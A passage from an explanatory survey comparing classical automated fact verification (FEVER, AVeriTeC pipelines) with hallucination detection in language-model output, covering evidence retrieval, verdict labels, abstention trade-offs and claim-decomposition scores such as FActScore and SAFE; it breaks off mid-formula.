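# How fact-checking with language models relates to classical automated fact verification

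## What are fact verification and hallucination detection?

Fact verification means judging a claim against outside evidence, such as an encyclopedia, a news archive or a table of official statistics. A claim is a statement that is either true or false and can be checked. Hallucination detection means finding false or unsupported statements in text written by a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Fact verification is older and grew out of journalism. Hallucination detection began with errors in machine translation and automatic summaries, and widened once people started asking chatbots questions.

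Fact verification and hallucination detection overlap a good deal. Checking a date in a chatbot's answer can be the same work as checking a date in a politician's speech. The main difference is what other information the checker can get. A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question twenty times and record the numbers it computes internally as it writes, which isn't possible with a politician.

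### The two tasks written out

An invented example is the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics." The birthplace, birth year and number of prizes are right, but "both in physics" is wrong because her second prize was in chemistry.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, give each task a formula. For fact verification it is

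$$p_{\mathrm{FV}} = D_{\mathrm{FV}}(y, E)$$

Here $y$ is the text of the claim, and $E$ is a body of trusted external evidence, such as passages from a search or entries in a database. $D_{\mathrm{FV}}$ is the verifier, which can be anything from a small classifier to a large language model. The result, $p_{\mathrm{FV}}$, estimates the probability that the claim is false, so it is near 1 when the claim conflicts with the evidence and near 0 when the claim agrees with it. For the Curie sentence, a verifier would search for passages about Curie, find one that mentions the chemistry prize, and return a high score. The formula does not include the author of the claim, so text written by a person and text written by a chatbot are checked in the same way.

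The formula for hallucination detection has more in it:

$$p_{\mathrm{HD}} = D_{\mathrm{HD}}(y, x, F_M, E)$$

$M$ is the generator, the language model that wrote the text, and $y$ is now its output. The input $x$ is whatever the user gave the model, such as a question, an instruction or a document to summarise. $F_M$ stands for the internal signals, which are measurements of the generator's behaviour. These are token probabilities, hidden activations and agreement among repeated samples. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Hidden activations are the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. Agreement among samples is called internal, but an outsider can measure it by asking the same question many times. $D_{\mathrm{HD}}$ is again the checking method, and $p_{\mathrm{HD}}$ is the estimated probability that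 the output contains a hallucination.

If a chatbot wrote the Curie sentence in reply to "Who was Marie Curie?", a detector could compare the probabilities that the model gave to "physics" and "chemistry" as the last word. It could also collect ten more answers and count how many mention a chemistry prize, or pass the model's activations to a classifier trained on true and false statements. These methods don't require a document about Curie, but they only provide information about the model, so they help only to the extent that the model's uncertainty correlates with its errors.

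Formally, fact verification is the special case of hallucination detection in which the checker ignores $x$ and $F_M$. Both formulas allow evidence. Su and colleagues observe that most hallucination detectors rarely use it, but this seems to be a convention of the field rather than part of the task. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, sort detection methods into five families. One of them, retrieval, is fact verification. The others rely on the model's uncertainty, on comparing meanings as vectors, on classifiers trained on labelled examples, and on consistency between answers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise describes detection as splitting a text into facts, checking each against external knowledge and adding up the scores, and likens this to traditional fact-checking.

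### Who wrote the claim, and what checks it

Asking where a claim came from and what is judging it clears up much of the confusion between fact verification and hallucination detection. Three situations need separate treatment.

| Situation | Author of the claim | Checker | What the checker can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model checks a person's claim | A person | A model | $y$ and $E$ |
| A separate verifier checks a model's text | The generator | Another model or program | $y$, $x$ and $E$; $F_M$ only with access to the generator |
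| Self-verification | The generator | The same model | $y$, $x$ and $F_M$; $E$ if it can search |

*Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (Miranda, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a newsroom tool that checks claims made by people. Given a claim, the tool retrieves passages from a document collection, predicts whether each one supports or refutes the claim, and returns a verdict. Its predictions were correct 58% of the time, and 59% of the evidence it returned was relevant. The tool was built well before current language models.

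*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a recent design for a separate verifier. The program splits generated text into atomic claims, each of which states one fact and makes sense alone. It then compares each claim with pieces of the source using an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. If the model confidently finds even one claim contradicted, the program flags the whole response. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a self-verification method that trains a model to reason about whether its own factual answers are valid, with no external verifier.

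These are worth keeping apart because the generator and the checker can make the same error for the same reason. A language model's parametric knowledge is what training has stored in its weights, as opposed to text it is given as input. If those weights store a falsehood about Curie, the model may generate a false sentence and then classify it as true. Su and colleagues make a related point about internal signals. A model that has learned a falsehood from its training text can repeat it with high confidence, so its uncertainty does not reveal the error. A classifier that reads the generator's activations therefore has some of the weaknesses of self-verification, even though it is a separate program.

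The formula for fact verification also leaves out parametric knowledge. If $D_{\mathrm{FV}}$ is itself a large language model, it can draw on facts stored in its parameters as well as on $E$.

### Supported, refuted, not enough information

Both formulas produce a single number, whereas the classical datasets mostly use three verdicts. The standard version comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large collection of claims that human annotators labelled after consulting Wikipedia. The annotators had to judge each claim as if the selected sentences were their only evidence. They labelled a claim "supported" if those sentences gave strong reason to believe it, "refuted" if they gave stronger reason to believe it was false, and "not enough information" (NEI) if nothing in Wikipedia could settle the matter.

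A claim is labeled refuted only when the evidence rules it out, which is a stricter test than many readers would apply. Thorne and colleagues advised NEI for the claim "Shakira is Canadian", even though Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were supposed to set aside their own knowledge. Similarly, the claim that Curie won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics, is NEI if the passage states only that she won two, but refuted if the passage describes her chemistry prize. NEI describes the state of the evidence, so a true claim can receive it.

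Researchers on hallucination differ in how they treat claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count any part of a summary that the input document does not support as a hallucination, which includes these claims. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, label each atomic claim true, false or unknown, and say that a text contains a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. Two laboratories could therefore agree about every sentence in a text and still report different hallucination rates. Su and colleagues use a two-way label for the final answer, and a single score of this kind cannot distinguish mixed evidence from no evidence.

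### When the source is wrong

Factuality is a statement's agreement with the world, while faithfulness is its agreement with a given source, whether or not the source is right. A statement that contradicts an accurate source is neither factual nor faithful, which is probably why people so often confuse the two terms.

*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes faithfulness from factuality using a source document that gives the title of the album *1989* as *1988*. A model that repeats "1988" is faithful to the source but factually wrong, while one that writes "1989" is factually right but unfaithful. Similarly, if a biography wrongly said that Curie won both her Nobel Prizes in physics, a summary that repeated the mistake would be faithful to the biography but factually wrong.

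*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the distinction treats every true answer as faithful. Its counterexample is a model that correctly answers 1998 when its source dates the founding of Google to 2001. But if truth and faithfulness are judged separately, that answer is simply true and unfaithful. The objection seems to apply only to careless use of the terms.

It is harder to decide which judgement should count when sources disagree. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who works on open questions may call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation state its reference (what counts as true), what the model could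 see, and a "conflict policy", a rule for which source wins when sources disagree. They concede that the choice of rule can be subjective. A written rule at least lets readers see what a given error rate measures.

In classical fact verification, a FEVER verdict of "supported" means that sentences in Wikipedia, as it stood in June 2017, back the claim. The claim is then faithful to a corpus that someone has decided to trust, but inferring that it is true also requires the corpus to be correct and up to date. For this reason, the notation in *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) attaches a time index to world knowledge.

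### Two origins

Journalists were checking politicians' statements by hand long before researchers tried to automate the work. In *Fact Checking*, Vlachos and Riedel (2014) defined fact-checking as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context, and proposed it as a task for language technology. They took examples from the fact-checking blog of the British broadcaster Channel 4 and from the American website PolitiFact, and mapped the verdicts of both onto a five-point scale from true to false. They kept 106 of 221 statements, dropping claims about causes, claims about the future, statements that did not concern facts, and statements the journalists had checked using material that was not available online.

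Their examples show why five points seemed necessary. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, had said that real household disposable income was rising. Channel 4's verdict amounted to half true, because the answer depended on the period chosen for comparison. Vlachos and Riedel also made finding the sources part of the task, unlike textual entailment, where a program receives both texts at the start. By 2021 the field had a settled outline, which *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production.

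The 2014 definition includes the speaker and the date, but FEVER's claims are not tied to any particular context. The formula with only $y$ and $E$ describes this later, simpler version of the task. Osborne's claim fits the formula only after someone adds the date and the country to the sentence.

According to Liu and colleagues, the word "hallucination" was first used in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summarization then adopted it. Maynez and colleagues had people read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, with three annotators for each summary, and found hallucinated content in more than 70% of the summaries. They called an error intrinsic if it garbled material from the article and extrinsic if it added something that was not in the article. Over 90% of the extrinsic additions were also false. The systems dated from 2020 or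 earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but researchers still use the terms.

With chatbots there was often no source document, and many authors extended the word "hallucination" to cover false statements about the world. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) are among those who resist this. In *HalluLens*, they reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. By their definition, a model whose training data stopped in September 2023, and which still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games, is out of date but not hallucinating. The distinction is sensible because the two problems have different remedies, but it is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data.

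Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be expressed confidently to count as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that it must, which would exclude a hedged error such as "perhaps both in physics, I'm not sure". They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

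### Why the datasets are separate

Su and colleagues attribute the split mainly to a practical incompatibility. A FEVER entry consists of a sentence written by a person and a label. No model generated the sentence, so there are no internal signals to record. A researcher can feed the sentence to a model and read off probabilities, but those describe how the model processes someone else's sentence rather than how it generates its own.

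A collection could store model outputs together with their signals, but Su and colleagues think that such collections soon become outdated. The stored answers come from particular models, which new models quickly replace. A detector that worked on the old models' activations may not work on those of the new models, and a fixed collection cannot test whether it does.

The separation also appears in literature reviews. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of fact-checking with language models, excluded by rule studies that only analysed hallucinations or internal consistency. But the two fields' datasets are more separate than their methods. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment measures tracked the faithfulness of summaries better than the usual summary scores did, and entailment was then the standard last step of fact verification.

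To compare both kinds of checker on the same text, Su and colleagues store questions with known answers instead of finished outputs. Any model can then answer the questions, producing a text to verify and internal signals at the same time.

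## How does the classical pipeline work, and what do language models change in it?

The classical pipeline finds documents, picks out the relevant sentences, compares them with the claim and returns a verdict. Thorne and colleagues built a simple system of this kind in 2018 to show how hard the FEVER dataset was. They measured each step separately, so readers can see where the errors began.

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote them by stating a fact from a Wikipedia sentence and then altering it, for example by negating it, swapping a name or making it more specific. Other annotators looked for evidence without knowing which sentence the claim came from. About 17% of the claims need more than one sentence of evidence. For example, checking the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States requires two Wikipedia articles, one that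 places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives the county's rank.

### How errors pass down the FEVER pipeline

For document retrieval, the 2018 system compared the words of the claim with the words of every Wikipedia page, gave more weight to rare words, and kept the five closest pages. Sentence selection used similar word matching to choose five sentences from those pages. An entailment model then received the five sentences joined together and gave the verdict by labelling the claim supported, refuted or NEI.

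If retrieval returns the page on the riots but misses the page on the county, no later step can recover the missing evidence. Thorne and colleagues found that the five retrieved pages contained a complete set of evidence for 55.30% of the claims that had any. After sentence selection, the figure fell to 44.22%.

These numbers put a ceiling on the final accuracy. The development set (the claims used for tuning) has equal numbers of all three labels. Suppose a perfect entailment model gets every NEI claim right, and every other claim for which complete evidence arrives. If $r$ is the share of those other claims with complete evidence, its accuracy is

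$$A_{\max} = \frac{1 + 2r}{3}$$

This gives 70.2% after document retrieval and 62.8% after sentence selection.

The real entailment model was right 80.82% of the time when it received the sentences the annotators had marked. If its errors had been independent of the earlier losses, the whole system would have scored about 51% (0.81 × 62.8%). It scored 32.57%, with a supported or refuted verdict counted as correct only if the right evidence came with it. A likely reason for the gap is that the model received many extra sentences, since the annotators had marked only about one in nine of those retrieved for the test set.

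NEI claims have no evidence sentences, so Thorne and colleagues trained the model on either random Wikipedia sentences or sentences from the page closest to the claim. The model trained on random sentences scored higher with clean evidence (88.00% against 80.82%) but lower in the full pipeline (23.53% against 32.57%). For NEI claims, real retrieval returns text that is on topic but doesn't settle the claim, and the model trained on random sentences often labelled these claims supported or refuted.

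Thorne and colleagues also examined 961 of the system's failures. In 58% of them, retrieval had found no correct evidence. In 14%, it had found suitable evidence, but the entailment model chose the wrong label. In 22%, the system had found evidence that the annotators had missed, so some of the measured failures were due to incomplete annotation in the dataset.

### AVeriTeC: real claims and web evidence

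FEVER's claims are artificial, and its evidence comes from one well-organised source, Wikipedia. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) pairs 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated with evidence from the web. It also supplies much of the context missing from FEVER, including each claim's speaker, publisher, date and most relevant place when these are known. Annotators rewrote claims that made no sense on their own, such as "we have 21 million unemployed".

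The evidence for each claim consists of questions, 2.6 on average, and their answers, each backed by a web source. One annotator wrote the questions, answered them and chose a verdict. Another annotator saw only the claim and the answers, and chose a verdict independently. If the two disagreed, new annotators tried again. If there was still disagreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped the claim.

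AVeriTeC has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence (the same idea as NEI), and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The last covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out. George Osborne's claim about household income, which was right for one period and wrong for another, would probably belong there.

Checking real claims also requires more inference. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that half of a population group had been vaccinated by 1 February. The evidence shows that 33% had been vaccinated by 31 January. No source says the claim is false, but a rise of 17 percentage points in a day is very unlikely.

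Evidence from the web can reveal the verdict, because a later article may report the fact-check. The annotators' search tool therefore showed only pages published before the claim. This filter is imperfect because Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong. About 6% of the answers in the development set still came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had covered the same claim earlier.

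### What a language model replaces or adds

Most early work used language models for the verdict step of the classical pipeline. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 69 papers. Of these, 53 were about verifying claims or detecting fake news, and 44 of those 53 used the model to choose a label. Only 13 papers used a model to find evidence, and only one of those had it write search queries.

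Writing queries is useful because a claim's own wording often makes a poor search query. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims and found that their baseline's searches, which used the claim and some generated questions, turned up useful evidence for nine. Searching with the annotators' questions would have found it for 16. Several later systems therefore use a language model before the search. Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) describe some of these systems, along with their own, in *ClaimCheck*. InFact breaks a claim into up to ten questions. HerO has a model write an imaginary fact-check and then looks for real text that resembles it, presumably because a fact-check shares more words with the evidence than the claim does.

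A model can also decide whether to search again. In ClaimCheck, a model writes the queries, summarises each page, combines the summaries and decides whether anything is missing. If so, it writes another query and repeats the process. This helps with claims like the one about the riots, where the first page gives the name of the county to look up next.

Sentence selection has become less necessary. When Thorne and colleagues removed it and passed whole pages to their entailment model, accuracy on the label alone fell by about ten points, even though the input contained more of the evidence. Recent language models can read much longer inputs. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes a system with only two parts, a retriever and a language model that writes out the evidence and the label. Its successor, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), retrieves whole documents, and its developers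 attribute most of their success to this and to using a recent model as large as their computing resources allowed.

Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues (2024), in *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models*, conclude that systems built on language models are less likely to pass errors from one step to the next. That is plausible where one model does the work of several steps, but the model still can't use a page that the search doesn't return. Another drawback of using one model throughout is that if it misinterprets the claim, the same error can affect every step. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, describe a baseline for claims with pictures that carries this risk, since Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the questions, answers them, chooses the verdict and writes the justification.

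Language models did not immediately improve the verdict step. In 2023 Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that BERT, a small model trained for the task, slightly outperformed general models of 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) when all had the annotators' evidence. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (Fontana, Corso and colleagues, 2025) tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters. These models were good at judging a claim when they had the fact-checking article about it. They were worse than a fine-tuned RoBERTa, another small model, at confirming true news, and giving them material from Google or Wikipedia did not help significantly. Both studies tested models from early 2025 or before.

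The written justification is the most visible addition. The AVeriTeC baseline already produced one with a separate small model, but a large model can write the reasons and the verdict in a single reply. Vykopal and colleagues report that a model tends to judge more accurately when it writes its explanation first, and that if it gives the verdict first, it may use the explanation to defend that verdict. Explanations can also contain invented evidence. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT, without search, about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens, it returned the right verdict but supported it with a nonexistent statement from the US Department of Agriculture.

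### How much the evidence adds

Putta and colleagues compared several systems, including two more that search the web, on the 500 claims of the AVeriTeC development set. PASS-FC adds dates and other context to the claim and checks whether it needs more evidence. DEFAME plans and searches in rounds.

| System | Model | Evidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted" | None | None | 61.0% |
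| Model alone | GPT-4o mini | None | 46.8% |
| Model alone | Qwen3-4B | None | 52.0% |
| Model alone | GPT-4o | None | 53.2% |
| DEFAME | GPT-4o | Web search | 70.5% |
| PASS-FC | GPT-4o | Web search | 72.0% |
| InFact | GPT-4o | Stored web pages | 72.4% |
| Model with search tool | GPT-4o | Web search, no date limit | 74.6% |
| HerO | Llama 3.1 70B | Stored web pages | 75.2% |
| ClaimCheck | Qwen3-4B | Web search | 76.4% |

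The fairest comparison uses the same model throughout. GPT-4o scored 53.2% without evidence and between 70.5% and 72.4% in the three systems built around it, a gain of 17 to 19 points. It scored 74.6% with OpenAI's search tool, but that result is less informative because the search had no date limit and often returned the articles that AVeriTeC's labels came from.

Fact-checkers mostly choose dubious claims, so 61.0% of the claims in the development set are labeled "refuted". A program that always answered "refuted" would score higher than all three models that were given no evidence, and only 10 to 15 points lower than the systems that were given evidence. The three models' answers may still be informative, since a model that spreads its answers over four verdicts can provide information and still score lower than a program that always gives the same one.

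Retrieval isn't enough by itself. Papelo, which asks follow-up questions and searches the web for answers, scored 41.5% with GPT-4o mini and all four verdicts, below the same model with no evidence. Putta and colleagues also tested ClaimCheck on a sample of 100 claims with Qwen3-4B's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before an answer, switched off. Accuracy fell from 75% to 54%, about what the model scored on the full set without evidence. Accuracy fell most when they switched thinking off only for summarising pages or only for the final verdict, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in reading the evidence.

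### Larger models, more votes or more roles

A developer with spare computing power could use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several roles. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (November 2026) compared these options without retrieval in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*. For each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, they gave every system the same fixed packet of evidence, usually eight passages. The packet contained the annotators' answers for that claim, and answers written for other claims filled the remaining space. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 NEI and 45 conflicting, so giving the same answer every time would score at most 35%.

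They tested a single verifier, which calls a model once, and a vote of five, which asks the same model five times with the passages in a different order each time. In their multi-role procedure, the Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger propose findings for and against the claim and must quote the evidence. Ordinary code checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then reads each quotation without being told what it is supposed to prove, and code derives the verdict from the findings that the auditor's reading confirms. If it confirms none, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as NEI.

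| Procedure | Correct of 300 | Decided verdicts | Decided verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one call | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, one call | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B, one call | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, one call | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Tribunal, 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% |

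The 27B model (27 billion parameters) got 30 fewer claims right than the 9B model. It abstained more often, answering NEI (not enough information) on 151 claims compared with 93 for the 9B model. When it gave any other verdict, it was correct more often than the 9B model.

In one claim, two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the attack and the sentence but doesn't name the men. The 9B model treated this as the same event and returned "supported", as the annotators had. The 27B model returned NEI because nothing in the evidence linked those names to the attack. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the 27B model arguably followed it more closely, but its answer was scored as an error.

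Whether this makes the 27B model worse depends on the penalty for a wrong verdict. In the published counts, when the models did not abstain, the 9B model gave 153 correct and 50 incorrect verdicts, and the 27B model gave 118 and 28. If an abstention scores zero, the 27B model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong verdict is more than about 1.6 times the credit for a right one. A newspaper deciding whether to accuse a politician of lying might well set the penalty higher than that.

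Abstention also explains the Tribunal's results. Pavlíček and colleagues tried six ways of assigning models to its roles, and the Tribunal on its own got between 153 and 164 claims right. With the 9B model in every role, it abstained on 132 claims, and the single 9B verifier had got 63 of those right. The Tribunal could also hardly ever return the "conflicting" verdict, which limited it to about 255 correct answers. Some abstentions came from a clumsy rule. For a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy, the packet held three figures between 8% and 11%. In one hearing, both proposing roles and the auditor treated these figures as a refutation, but the code rejected the finding because the claim didn't name a period.

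The Tribunal worked better as a second opinion. Using its verdict when it reached one, and the single 9B verifier's verdict otherwise, got 195 claims right. That is almost the same as the vote of five, with similar compute, but the Tribunal also leaves a record of quotations that a person can inspect. It overturned seven of the verifier's correct verdicts.

Most of the Tribunal's behaviour came from the auditor. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models proposed the findings. Choosing an auditor from another developer didn't make the errors more independent. When the 27B Qwen model and the Gemma model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims. Using models in separate roles, or even from separate companies, is therefore weak evidence that the checking is independent.

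Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims, so the sensible answer was usually NEI. The 9B model still gave a verdict other than NEI on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model did so on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the official label, so the models may have relied on memory, or the remaining passages may have been somewhat relevant to the claim. The larger model was more cautious both with and without the evidence.

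The result does not establish a general rule that smaller models check facts better. The researchers developed the prompts on the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine and turned off their reasoning. They did not test the strongest commercial models. The gain from voting was small, at 3.3 points with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 6.7.

### Where the errors arise

Tests with fixed packets cannot measure how often a system fails to find the evidence. In the companion paper *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence through a whole pipeline built on the same 9B model. They used 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a set of Wikipedia claims written to be difficult. They checked each claim twice, once against a small store holding little besides the annotated evidence and once against the full collection. For the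 Wikipedia claims, the small store held about 50 passages and the full collection held 20.8 million.

The table covers the errors on claims that have annotated evidence, with a single search per claim.

| What happened to the annotated evidence | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the store but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it but it did not reach the verifier | 2 | 3 |
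| The program failed to complete | 4 | 2 |
| It reached the verifier and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| All errors | 62 | 90 |

With the small stores, nearly all the errors occurred after retrieval. The most common error, which happened 34 times, was an NEI verdict on a claim that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. In 33 of those cases, the verifier had received the complete evidence. The model itself returned NEI in 15 of the 33, and in the other 18 the system's validation rules changed the model's supported or refuted verdict to NEI.

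These rules are short checks meant to stop the system from asserting something it can't support. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence describing the holiday as honouring those contributions, and the model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted. But the model wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because there was no supporting passage, the rules changed the verdict to NEI, so the final answer was wrong even though the retrieval and the reasoning were right.

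Another rule applied extra scrutiny to claims that report what someone said. It identified them by certain verbs, so it wrongly included "35% of revenue goes to states", where "states" is a noun. This rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. Together the rules cut the number of correct verdicts on the 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65, a loss that anyone measuring only final accuracy would have attributed to the model.

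The model's own abstentions are harder to classify as mistakes. It did not accept a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as proof that the film isn't horror, though the annotators did. NEI is a defensible answer by the reasoning FEVER's guidelines applied to Shakira's citizenship, because a film can belong to two genres. On AVeriTeC, the model often abstained when the evidence traced a claim to a satirical website but didn't directly address the supposed event. The annotators' inference seems more reasonable in these cases.

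Pavlíček and colleagues gave another set of fixed packets to ten models. All ten abstained on some claims labeled supported or refuted, at rates from 8% to 38%, and the 9B model abstained least. The researchers had not checked that these packets were complete, so some abstentions may have been correct.

When claims were checked against the full collections, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. Retrieval has improved a good deal since 2018. The verifier received complete evidence for 54 of the 66 FEVER claims that had any (82%), compared with 44% in the original baseline, though the samples and passage lengths differ.

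The drop on Wikipedia claims had another cause. The number of errors on claims with evidence stayed at 27, and almost all of the drop came from claims labelled NEI. On FEVER, the system got 24 of these 34 claims right with the small store and 6 with the full one. The small store often held nothing on the subject, so NEI was easy to predict. The full store held related pages, and the model tended to return "supported" or "refuted". This looks like the weakness of the 2018 entailment model that had learned NEI from random sentences. However, Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the new verdicts were justified, and some of the labels may be wrong.

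On AVeriTeC, retrieval was a larger problem. All 37 cases of evidence missing from the store were AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked at least one page the annotators had cited. But a missing page doesn't prove that retrieval caused the error, since other pages may contain the same information. The system was still right on 23 of the 60 such claims.

More searching did little to recover the loss. Pavlíček and colleagues tried two methods. The first asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient and searches again if it isn't, and the second plans questions in advance. On the full collections, both scored within three points of a single search. When the researchers repeated the comparison under steadier conditions, the first method gained one to four points. A more independent agent, which chose its own searches and used eight to eleven model calls per claim, gained four points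 on FEVER and six on AVeriTeC but lost five on FEVER 2.0. Differences of that size are hard to interpret because rerunning the single search changed its accuracy by two to five points. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, with an interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher.

One method clearly made results worse. It planned a chain of up to four questions and inserted each answer into the next question, which the claim about the riots seems to require. The researchers tested it only on the small stores, where it lost 14 to 23 points. In 154 runs across its three versions, some step of the chain produced a reply that the program could not use. The verifier still returned a verdict in each of those runs, but they all counted as failures in the scoring.

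## How is generated text turned into claims that can be checked?

FEVER and AVeriTeC provide claims that are ready to check, but a chatbot's answer is ordinary prose, with several facts in one sentence and pronouns that refer back to another. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged about 155 words and contained about 35 facts each. Wikipedia supported some but not all of the facts in 40% of the sentences. A single verdict on such a sentence is hard to interpret, so most checkers first split the text into atomic claims.

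### From prose to a score

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics. Her courage is an inspiration to us all." Most systems take these steps, though not always in this order:

1. Choose what is checkable. The second sentence is an opinion, so the program drops it.
2. Split the rest into parts, such as "born in Warsaw" and "both in physics".
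3. Rewrite each part so that it stands alone, which researchers call decontextualisation. "Both in physics" becomes "Both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in physics."
4. Verify each claim, usually against retrieved evidence.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score, or into one verdict on the whole text.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), the model rewrites each sentence before splitting it, while it still has the whole sentence. It also lists any relations that the parts must preserve, such as cause, time and negation.

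### FActScore

FActScore is the origin of this design. The score of a response $y$ is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

$A_y$ is the list of atomic claims in the response and $C$ is a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. The term in the sum is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, so $f(y)$ is the supported share, or precision. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't lower the score. Every claim has the same weight. Using the formula also means assuming that the source doesn't contradict itself and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose biographies because these assumptions roughly hold for them.

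FActScore evaluated biographies of 183 people written by three systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the text into claims, and annotators then divided 18% of these further and merged 34%. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

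Two people labelled the same claims for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. These figures don't measure disagreement about how to split the text into claims, because both people received text that was already split.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions, and reported an error rate below 2%. That figure is the gap between the average automatic and human scores, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. The version that judged individual claims best used ChatGPT with retrieved passages. Its F1 for spotting unsupported claims (a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms) was 87.5 on InstructGPT's text, 80.2 on ChatGPT's and 65.8 on PerplexityAI's. It still accepted too many unsupported claims and overestimated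 ChatGPT's FActScore by 6.8 points. A version built on a small Llama model was worse at judging individual claims, but its score for ChatGPT was within 0.4 points of the human one. For PerplexityAI, it was off by 9.9 points. Getting the error below 2% therefore requires choosing the right checker for each generator, which is difficult without human labels.

### SAFE and F1@K

A model can get a perfect FActScore by saying very little. For example, a response that says only "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" scores 100%. SAFE (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for how many facts a response gives. It covers subjects other than biography and uses Google Search to find evidence. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE prepares claims in three stages: extracting them, revising vague references, and removing claims that aren't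 relevant to the question.

If a response has $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, then

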